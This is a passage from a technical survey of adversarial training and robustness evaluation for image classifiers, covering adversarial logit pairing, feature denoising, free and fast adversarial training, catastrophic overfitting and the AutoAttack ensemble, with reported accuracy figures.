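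"Adversarial Logit Pairing" (ALP) describes training an Inception v3 for about six days on 53 machines with one GPU each. The tests covered single-step and multi-step attacks towards a random class or the least likely class, with perturbation budgets up to 16/255, step sizes up to 2/255 and at most 10 steps. The paper reports the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, which was 0.7% for a standard network and 1.5% for the single-step training of 2016. Training on a mixture of clean and PGD images raised it to 3.9%, and adding the logit pairing penalty raised it to 27.9%. A ResNet-101 trained with ALP reached 30.2%. Clean accuracy was about 72%.

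ALP networks were also a good source of transferred attacks. Adversarial images computed on one reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues suggested that earlier transferred attacks had been weak because they came from networks trained on attacks of only one or two steps.

Ten steps is a short attack, and longer attacks soon overturned the robustness claim. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ResNet that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. Using the released test code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At 16/255, the attack with random targets made the model predict the target class 98.6%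 of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

These figures fit the inequalities above, because 0.1% is below 0.6%, which is below the 1.4% of images that were not classified as their target class. If the two targeted figures cover the same images, the remaining 0.8% were classified as neither the true class nor the target.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't disprove the 27.9% figure, but it does make the figure hard to trust, because the unreleased models used the same method and had been tested only against attacks of at most ten steps.

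Attacks with few steps seem to have failed because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images, it was sometimes lower and bumpier close to the image than for a standard network. PGD generally needed more steps to get past this region, but it eventually did. The random target had little to do with the inflated result. A success rate of 98.6% means that the attack could make the model assign the average image to roughly 985 of the 999 wrong classes, so nearly any target would expose the model's weakness.

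Training with random targets raises a separate concern. The min-max objective uses the permitted change that most increases the loss for the correct class, but ALP trained on changes that push the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Most random classes are unrelated to the correct one, so the network may remain easy to push towards a similar class. Engstrom and colleagues say that the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet models does not apply to adversarial training, or to showing that a defence is secure. Athalye, one of those colleagues, had co-written the advice, so their account is a good guide to what it meant.

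### Feature denoising

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* followed in December 2018 with much longer attacks, of up to 2,000 PGD steps. The tests used all 50,000 validation images, with a budget of 16/255 and a random target for each image. The paper measured accuracy under these attacks, so any wrong answer counted as an error, even if it was not the target class.

The method starts from an observation about a network's intermediate layers. A change that is faint in the pixels grows as it passes through the network, and in the middle layers it appears as strong activity in parts of the image that contain nothing relevant. The researchers added blocks that smooth this activity away. The best version used non-local means, which replaces the value $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

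$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight $w$ depends on how the features at the two positions compare, and $C(x)$ normalises the result. Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block passes the smoothed values through a small learned layer and adds them back to its original input. Without the learned layer, accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the original input the network failed to train.

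Training used only attacked images, each produced by 30 PGD steps towards a random class. Training a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. That network kept 52.5% accuracy against 10 attack steps and 39.2% against 2,000. Adding four denoising blocks raised these to 55.7% and 42.6%. Accuracy changed little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so the attack had nearly converged and more steps would probably not have lowered accuracy further.

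Even a smaller ResNet-101 without denoising scored 49.7% against a 10-step attack, compared with 27.9% for ALP on Inception v3. The architectures and other details differ, but most of the improvement over ALP seems to have come from the training. Clean accuracy fell from about 79% with ordinary training to 62.3% for the plain ResNet-152 and 65.3% for the version with denoising.

Qin and colleagues later attacked these two published ResNet-152 networks without a fixed target. The table shows their results on 1,000 images alongside the original random-target accuracies, and includes the released ALP model for comparison.

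| Model at 16/255 | Random target reached | Random-target accuracy | Untargeted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, released ResNet | 98.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 40.0% | 39.2% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 38.0% | 42.6% | 7.5% |

The denoising network's robust accuracy is 35 points lower when any wrong class counts as a success for the attack. Different test images can't explain the drop, because the network's clean accuracy was 66.8% on the 1,000 images and 65.3% on the full set. The attacks also differ in other ways, such as the loss they maximise, but the choice of target is by far the most likely cause. A target success rate of 38% implies that the attack can reach about 380 wrong classes for the average image. An untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any one of them, whereas a randomly chosen target is often not among them. Training on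 random targets may also have made the network more vulnerable to untargeted attacks.

The benefit of the denoising blocks also looks less certain under untargeted attacks. On the same published networks, the blocks added 3.4 points of accuracy under random-target attacks but only 1.2 points under untargeted attacks. When Qin and colleagues trained both designs themselves at 4/255, the version with denoising scored 38.9% and the version without it scored 39.7%. Differences this small on 1,000 images could easily be noise, so there is no clear evidence that the blocks help against untargeted attacks.

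Denoising did well against black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model. An entry based on it won a 2018 competition in which a classifier got credit for an image only if it correctly classified every version submitted by 48 attackers, with changes of up to 32/255. It scored 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. Under the same rule, the 2017 competition's winning defence scored 0.04% on ImageNet images altered by that year's five best attacks, while the plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1%. Accuracy was only 7.5% under the white-box untargeted attack, even with the maximum change halved, probably because that attack could see the model.

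### Random targets at 4/255

At the usual ImageNet budget, random targets can make an adversarially trained network look almost perfectly robust. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) provide an example in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. They wanted to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and attributed the loss to using the same training budget for every image. Some images are so close to another class that the full budget can turn them into a different object, while others could withstand more.

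They therefore gave each training image its own budget and adjusted it during training. The algorithm first attacks the image with slightly more than its previous budget. If the network still gives the correct class, the budget goes up. If not, the algorithm attacks again at the previous budget and keeps that budget if the network classifies the image correctly. If the network fails again, the budget goes down. The algorithm then averages the new value with the old one, so budgets change gradually.

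For ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues followed the denoising paper's protocol, including random targets, and ran 1,000 PGD steps. Their baseline was ordinary adversarial training with a fixed budget of 16/255. The table shows random-target accuracy for ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.80% | 0.64% | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
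| Adversarial, adaptive budget | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The baseline's accuracy under a random-target attack at 4/255 is 50.89%, only 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, but this is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. An untargeted attack can lower accuracy much further. The ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues trained at 4/255 lost 29.5 points to an untargeted attack at that budget, even though a random-target attack succeeded on only 0.5% of images. The baseline here was trained at a budget four times as large, which probably helps it at 4/255, so it might lose less than 29.5 points, but its random-target score can't show how much less.

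In the same paper, Balaji and colleagues used untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 83.20% accuracy on clean images to 42.36% at 8/255. ImageNet looks much easier to defend in the paper's tables, partly because the CIFAR-10 attacker could change each pixel value by twice as much, and partly because the ImageNet attacker had to reach one particular class out of 999.

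The convention also makes it hard to compare training methods. At 4/255 the adaptive network leads the baseline by 10.6 points, almost the same as its 11.7-point lead on clean images. At 16/255 it trails by 13.1 points. The test at 4/255 is thus mostly a second measurement of clean accuracy, and the adaptive network could lead on it even if an untargeted attack at 4/255 lowered its accuracy more than the baseline's. The table shows a slight sign of this, since the adaptive network loses 1.2 points between clean images and 4/255 and the baseline loses only 0.1.

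Random-target attacks show that the standard ResNet-50 is not robust, reducing its accuracy to 0.64% at 4/255. For most of its images, perturbations of this size must be able to produce hundreds of different wrong classes, so almost any random target works. These attacks are much less useful for comparing robust networks at 4/255, because there may be fewer than ten wrong classes that a perturbation can produce for a given image.

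### Are errors between similar classes harmless?

The best argument for random targets is that many untargeted errors may not matter. Ozbulak and colleagues give the most direct evidence of which errors attacks cause. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven standard networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 cases in which an image altered using one network fooled another. They then used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check whether the wrong class was in the same group as the correct one. The last column below gives the rate expected if the wrong class were random.

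| Group | Classes in group | Errors within group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The network usually still classified an attacked image of a dog as some kind of dog. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors plausible misclassifications, and ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. Accuracy under untargeted attacks on all 1,000 classes would understate robustness for an application that only needs to tell dogs from other objects.

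The study is limited as evidence about robust accuracy because its networks had no adversarial training, its attacks were transferred, and its PGD budget was 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255. A white-box attack at 4/255 on a robust network might produce a different mix of errors. I would expect similar classes to be at least as common among those errors, since they should need less change to reach, but the study did not test this.

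Random targets can also help distinguish between networks. Untargeted attacks at 16/255 did little to separate the networks that Qin and colleagues tested, but target success rates ranged from 38.0% to 43.8%. The target success rate is also the relevant measure for attackers who need the network to output a particular class, although a real attacker would choose that class for a reason, and it might be easier or harder to reach than average.

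Random-target accuracy is still not a good measure of harmful errors. A randomly chosen target can be similar to the correct class, and it is usually not one of the wrong answers that attacks cause. Ozbulak and colleagues found that most of these wrong answers were among the four most likely wrong classes for the unaltered image. A random target is one of those four only 0.4% of the time.

Random-target evaluation also misses most of the harmful errors. Suppose an attacker can make a classifier mistake a photograph of a dog for any of ten wrong classes, eight of them other breeds and two of them vehicles. A user who doesn't care about breeds would count only the two vehicles as harmful. The attacker can always cause a harmful error by targeting either vehicle, but a single random target will be one of them only 0.2% of the time. Random-target accuracy therefore overstates robustness even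 for this user.

A better test for that user would let the attacker choose any class outside the correct group and count an image as robust only if every such attack failed. Merging similar classes before the attack has the same effect. Merging may not help a weak model, since the standard ResNet-50 also lost nearly all its accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues published a simplified version of the ImageNet hierarchy so other researchers could report which classes models assign to attacked images. Using this hierarchy with an untargeted attack would show how many errors stay within a group, but an attack that stops at the nearest wrong breed may miss a more serious error.

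## Adversarial training at ordinary cost, 2019–2020

The first ImageNet networks that resisted multi-step attacks took far more computation to train than ordinary networks. In ordinary training, each weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the class scores and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Adversarial training with $K$ PGD steps takes $K+1$ such pairs, one for each step and one for the update. Ninety epochs (passes through the training set) of ordinary ImageNet training take about 115 million pairs, counting one per image. With the 30 attack steps used for feature denoising, the same number of epochs takes about 3.6 billion pairs, 31 times as many.

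Adversarially training one ResNet-152 on ImageNet took about 6,700 GPU-hours on 128 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues cited this case and Adversarial Logit Pairing, which used 53 GPUs, when they wrote that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could do adversarial training at ImageNet resolution. They slightly exaggerated the number of GPUs, but few university groups had even 53. By January 2020, researchers could train a moderately robust ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four consumer GPUs.

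### Free adversarial training

A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers to the input. It can therefore produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixel values together, at little extra cost. PGD training uses only one of the two each time, since the attack steps need the pixel gradient and the weight update needs the weight gradient. Shafahi and colleagues used both. Their algorithm keeps a perturbation $\delta$, which starts at zero, and repeats three steps $m$ times on each batch:

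1. Run the altered images $x+\delta$ through the network and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.
3. Update the perturbation with the pixel gradient from the same pass: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, then move any value outside the budget back to its edge.

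Replaying each batch $m$ times gives every image $m$ attack steps before the next batch instead of one, each against slightly newer weights. To keep the total number of weight updates the same, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by $m$. A run that uses as much compute as 92 ordinary epochs, with $m=4$, goes through the data only 23 times. The perturbation left over from one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

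The number of replays involves a trade-off. The table shows ResNet-50 results at 2/255 under untargeted PGD-100.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free, $m=2$ | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free, $m=4$ | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free, $m=6$ | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free, $m=8$ | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Shafahi and colleagues report in their abstract that a network trained for two days on four P100 GPUs keeps 40% accuracy under PGD. The abstract does not give the perturbation bound, which is 2/255, half the usual one. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with each minibatch replayed four times ($m=4$) had 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under PGD-100. Each run took under 200 GPU-hours. The attacks were untargeted in both training and testing, and the researchers believed that nobody had previously succeeded with untargeted adversarial training on ImageNet.

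Free training is faster than conventional adversarial training but gives lower accuracy on the same network. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 at 4/255 conventionally, with two PGD steps per update. It reached 64.1% accuracy on clean images and 36.3% under PGD-100, both about four points higher than the free-trained ResNet-50. But training took a week instead of two days, 3.5 times as long, while the $K+1$ rule predicts a factor of three. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 roughly matched the conventional ResNet-50, with 64.4% clean accuracy and 36.0% under PGD-100. It still took less time, about five days, but the larger network needs more compute to run afterwards.

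### One step from a random start

Free training takes single steps the size of the full perturbation budget, much like the single-step training that had failed in 2016, yet it produces networks that withstand PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that the important difference was the starting point. Earlier single-step training always started from the unaltered image, whereas free training starts from an old perturbation. A perturbation made for other images is unlikely to be a good guess, so they reasoned that any non-zero start might work.

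They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. A network trained with single-step attacks that started from zero perturbation had 0% robust accuracy. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%, and starting from a random one gave 44.0%. Making the step 25% longer than the budget raised the random-start result to 46.1%.

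The resulting method, often called fast adversarial training, draws each value of $\delta$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, takes one gradient-sign step of size $1.25\varepsilon$, and moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. It then updates the weights once. In units of 1/255, a budget of 4 gives a step of 5. A pixel value that starts 3 below its original and moves up ends 2 above it, while one that starts 1 above and moves up would end 6 above, so it is moved back to 4. Training images therefore contain changes of many sizes.

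With $K=1$, each update takes two forward and backward passes, twice as many as in free training. But fast training needs far fewer updates when combined with methods others had developed to speed up ordinary training, including a learning rate that rises and then falls, lower-precision arithmetic, and smaller images in the early epochs. Fifteen epochs were enough on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues compared the result with their own rerun of free training, again using ResNet-50 and a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

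| Budget | Training | Clean | PGD-50, 10 restarts | Hours on 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Fast | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 |
| 2/255 | Free, $m=4$ | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52 |
| 4/255 | Fast | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 |
| 4/255 | Free, $m=4$ | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52 |

Robust accuracy is about the same for the two methods, but fast training loses another 3.5 to 5 points on clean images. Wong and colleagues say fast training is as effective as PGD training, but their results only partly support this. On ImageNet they compared it only with free training, and a network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with two-step PGD had scored 36.3% at 4/255 under a similar attack. On CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for the single-step method.

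Most of the time saved on CIFAR-10 came from the speed-ups and a different network, rather than from the single step. The original seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. With these changes, seven-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, more than 280 times faster. Single-step training reached the same accuracy in 6.3 minutes, a further factor of about 2.8. Free training benefited less from the speed-ups on ImageNet. Given the same computation as fast training, it reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, although Wong and colleagues did not tune the settings for it.

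Single-step training had produced gradient masking before, so a good score under PGD was not fully convincing. Wong and colleagues therefore trained two small MNIST networks, one with single steps and one with PGD, and used an exact solver to check every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The single-step network was provably correct on 96.8% of images and the PGD network on 96.7%. This rules out masking as the source of the small single-step network's robustness, but the solver cannot handle larger networks.

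### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail suddenly. A network may become steadily more robust for many epochs and then, within a couple of epochs, fall to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its own training images. Its accuracy under the single-step attack remains high, so the failure is not visible in the training loss. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, because the network has learned to resist only the images that the single-step attack produces.

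In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks loses its robustness to iterated ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this happened when the attack started from the unaltered image, and also with a random start if the step was longer than about 11/255. The learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can also cause it. Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 ImageNet network fits the same pattern, since it resisted single-step attacks but not iterated ones.

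The trainer can easily detect this failure by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and can stop if accuracy has collapsed. Stopping in time preserved some robustness in the CIFAR-10 settings that had failed. Training with attacks that started from the unaltered image, for example, reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of 0% when stopped early, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, compared with 83.8% for the best fast network.

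Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training images. A single step from the unaltered image moves every value by the full budget. The random start in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* moves each value by half the budget before a half-size gradient step, so every value ends up either unchanged or moved by the full budget. A network can learn to handle only these changes and remain vulnerable to those in between. Consistent with this explanation, the PGD perturbations that fooled the collapsed networks contained more intermediate values than those for a healthy network. In ten training runs on MNIST with each method, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% (standard deviation 36.1 points) with the *Ensemble Adversarial Training* start and 86.2% (standard deviation 0.75 points) with Wong and colleagues' version.

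This can't be the whole explanation. Free training starts from zero and moves in full steps, so its perturbations also consist only of values at zero or at the edge, yet it produces robust networks. Replaying each batch or carrying perturbations over to new images may protect free training in some other way. The problem has also persisted beyond fast training, and *SORA*, from 2026, still includes plain single-step training as a baseline to test whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

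### Penalising a curved loss

In 2019, Qin and colleagues had already seen what looks like the same failure in CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and had traced it to a jagged loss surface around each image. A gradient predicts how the loss will change if the loss is roughly linear, so they measured the largest error in that prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\,\big|$$

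Here $L(x)$ is the loss on image $x$, and $\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$ is the change that the gradient predicts. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the original image and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.3 for some perturbation, but the actual loss there is 2.0. The error is 1.2, and a short attack that follows the gradient could easily miss this perturbation. $\gamma$ was around 10 in the networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more.

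The actual change in the loss can't exceed the predicted change plus the error:

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

If both terms on the right are small for every permitted $\delta$, no permitted change can raise the loss much. Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks on clean images with a penalty for each term:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,|\delta_*^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)|$$

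The linear prediction is most wrong at the perturbation $\delta_*$, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ scale the penalties. For each batch, the trainer takes a few gradient steps to look for $\delta_*$, computes the penalties at the point it finds and updates the network's weights. This search can miss the true maximum, as any attack can, so the inequality is a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't certify the trained network.

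The search needs few steps. On CIFAR-10, training with two search steps gave 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 at 4/255 with two search steps and compared it with a ResNet-152 they had trained adversarially with 30 steps. They tested both models on 1,000 images with their untargeted attack.

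| ResNet-152 at 4/255 | Clean | Untargeted attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 69.2% | 39.7% | 36 hours |
| Local linearity penalty, 2 steps | 72.7% | 47.0% | 7 hours |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 7.3-point difference, since the 95% margin for such a difference is a little over 4 points. The network with the penalty is also more accurate on clean images, perhaps because its main loss uses clean images while adversarial training uses only altered ones. The advantage disappears at 16/255, where the penalty needed ten steps, clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, and robust accuracy was no better than that of published adversarially trained networks.

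Both runs used 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, so even the seven-hour run took a lot of computation. Based on the number of passes alone, cutting the steps from 30 to two should make training about ten times faster, but the measured speedup was fivefold. The penalty contains a gradient, so differentiating it to update the weights takes extra computation, which probably explains much of the difference.

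### Clean accuracy and transfer

Other groups accepted the extra computation of a few PGD steps and trained networks as tools for further research. In *Robustness (Python Library)*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) published software for adversarial training and two robust ResNet-50 networks. The network trained at 4/255 has 62.42% clean accuracy. Its listed robust accuracy at 4/255 is 33.58% in one measurement and 33.38% in another, which is between the free and two-step networks of Shafahi and colleagues. The network trained at 8/255 has higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (19.63% compared with 13.13%) but slightly lower robust accuracy at 4/255 (33.06%). At 4/255 it resists the attack on a larger share of the images it classifies correctly (69% compared with 54%), but its lower clean accuracy of 47.91% offsets this advantage.

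In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained and released a much larger collection of networks. It includes ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and versions of ResNet-50 with two and four times the width. They used nine Euclidean budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Each network trained for 90 epochs with three attack steps per update, which takes about four times as much computation as standard training. The table gives clean accuracy for the L-infinity networks, with standard training in the first column.

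| Network | Standard | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 66.1% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | 77.0% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 60.8% |

Training at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy less in larger networks, by 17.3 points for ResNet-18, 11.9 for ResNet-50 and 8.6 for the double-width network. Accuracy also depends on the training recipe, as this ResNet-50 is 6.6 points more accurate at 8/255 than the one from the robustness library.

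Salman and colleagues mainly studied transfer learning, which means reusing a network trained on ImageNet for another task. Standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training should have been a handicap. They adapted networks to each of 12 image datasets, both by retraining only the last layer and by retraining all the weights. The accuracies below are on unaltered images, so they measure the usefulness of the learned features, not robustness.

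| Dataset | Last layer: standard | Last layer: robust | All weights: standard | All weights: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

With only the last layer retrained, the robust networks had the higher average on all 12 datasets. The median gain was under three points, but the two CIFAR datasets gained far more than the rest. With all weights retrained, the average gain was less than one point. Robust networks were also better starting points for object detection and outlining objects in photographs.

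These headline results come from networks trained with Euclidean budgets, and Salman and colleagues chose the best budget for each dataset. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other datasets. A network robust enough to matter for security is therefore usually not the best one to transfer. For L-infinity budgets, the published comparison covers only the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the last layer gave 93.4% accuracy for the 4/255 ResNet-50 and 78.2% for the standard network. Retraining all the weights gave 97.9% and 97.1%, respectively.

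Salman and colleagues suggest that image resolution explains why the best budget varies. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels across turns each original pixel into a block of about 49 pixels, so the differences between classes are large compared with the budget. By contrast, the fine details that separate two aircraft models may be smaller than the changes a robust network has learned to ignore. When the researchers shrank all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best budgets became similar to those for CIFAR. They treat this as support rather than proof, because resolution is only a rough measure of how fine the relevant details are.

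### The original attacks and AutoAttack

RobustBench later retested CIFAR-10 networks from several of these projects with AutoAttack. All figures below are for 8/255.

| Training method | Original attack | Original accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | PGD-20 | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| Fast (Wong and colleagues) | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | Each wrong class in turn | 52.81% | 52.84% |

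The PGD figures were two to three points too high. Some of the drop for fast training may be chance variation, since the 46.1% is an average over three training runs. The attack that Qin and colleagues ran against each wrong class was as strong as AutoAttack, but it took too much computation to run on ImageNet, so their 47.0% comes from the untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack had left the same network with 54.95% accuracy, about two points more than the stronger attack did. The ImageNet figure is probably also too high, and the error could be larger there because an attacker has 999 wrong classes to try instead of nine.

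## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard, 2020–2021

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack that tested it, including its loss, step size and number of steps. AutoAttack replaced these choices with a fixed procedure. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran it on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the exception, Qin and colleagues had used an attack that tried each wrong class in turn.

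AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
2. The same kind of PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss called DLR.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, so a robust image has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random trials. AutoAttack is slow on large networks. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on an H100 GPU to run it on 1,000 images with one large ImageNet model. At that rate, 5,000 images would take 27 hours.

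### A step size that adjusts itself

With a fixed step size, PGD overshoots if the step is large and progresses slowly if it is small. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$. At the usual ImageNet budget that is 8/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement:

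$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the current step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. In a 100-step run, the attack checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss (fewer than 17 of 22 at the first check). It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far, which makes the later search more local.

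Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The average gain was modest, with Auto-PGD reducing accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Switching both to the DLR loss lowered these averages to 48.53% and 50.47%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

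### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Let $z_i$ be the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The gradient of the loss for correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If $p_y$ is almost 1, every term is almost 0. If the correct class's score leads by 150, the probability of any other class is about $10^{-65}$, too small for the usual 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's answers.

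Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 with 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the nine-target version with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running ordinary PGD also exposed much of the weakness.

The difference between two scores, which Qin and colleagues used as a loss, doesn't vanish in this way, but it still depends on the scale. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides it by another difference:

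$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_s - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $s$ is the wrong class with the highest score, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score among all classes. If the correct class scores 10 and the next three score 8, 5 and 3, the loss is $(8-10)/(10-5) = -0.4$. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss. The loss becomes positive when another class scores higher than the correct one.

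For a chosen target class $t$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the loss for that target would always be $-1$, in this example $(5-10)/(10-5)$, so its gradient would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss is $-5/6$ in this example and can vary with the scores.

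### FAB and Square

FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and searches for a small change to the image that crosses it. If the smallest change it finds is within the perturbation budget, the image is not robust. FAB's untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at each step, which on ImageNet means 1,000 gradients of 150,528 values each. AutoAttack therefore uses a version that targets one class at a time, with the same nine target classes as the second attack.

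Square is a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but a defence can't stop it by hiding gradients. FAB did not reduce the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from its clean value of 79.28%, while Square reduced it to 20.44%. On another network, gradient-based attacks worked with the right loss. The cross-entropy attack left its accuracy at 89.48% and Square left it at 35.82%, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero.

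These cases show why it helps to combine different attacks. Among the models Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the most effective of the four attacks did on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for the targeted DLR attack.

### Nine likely classes

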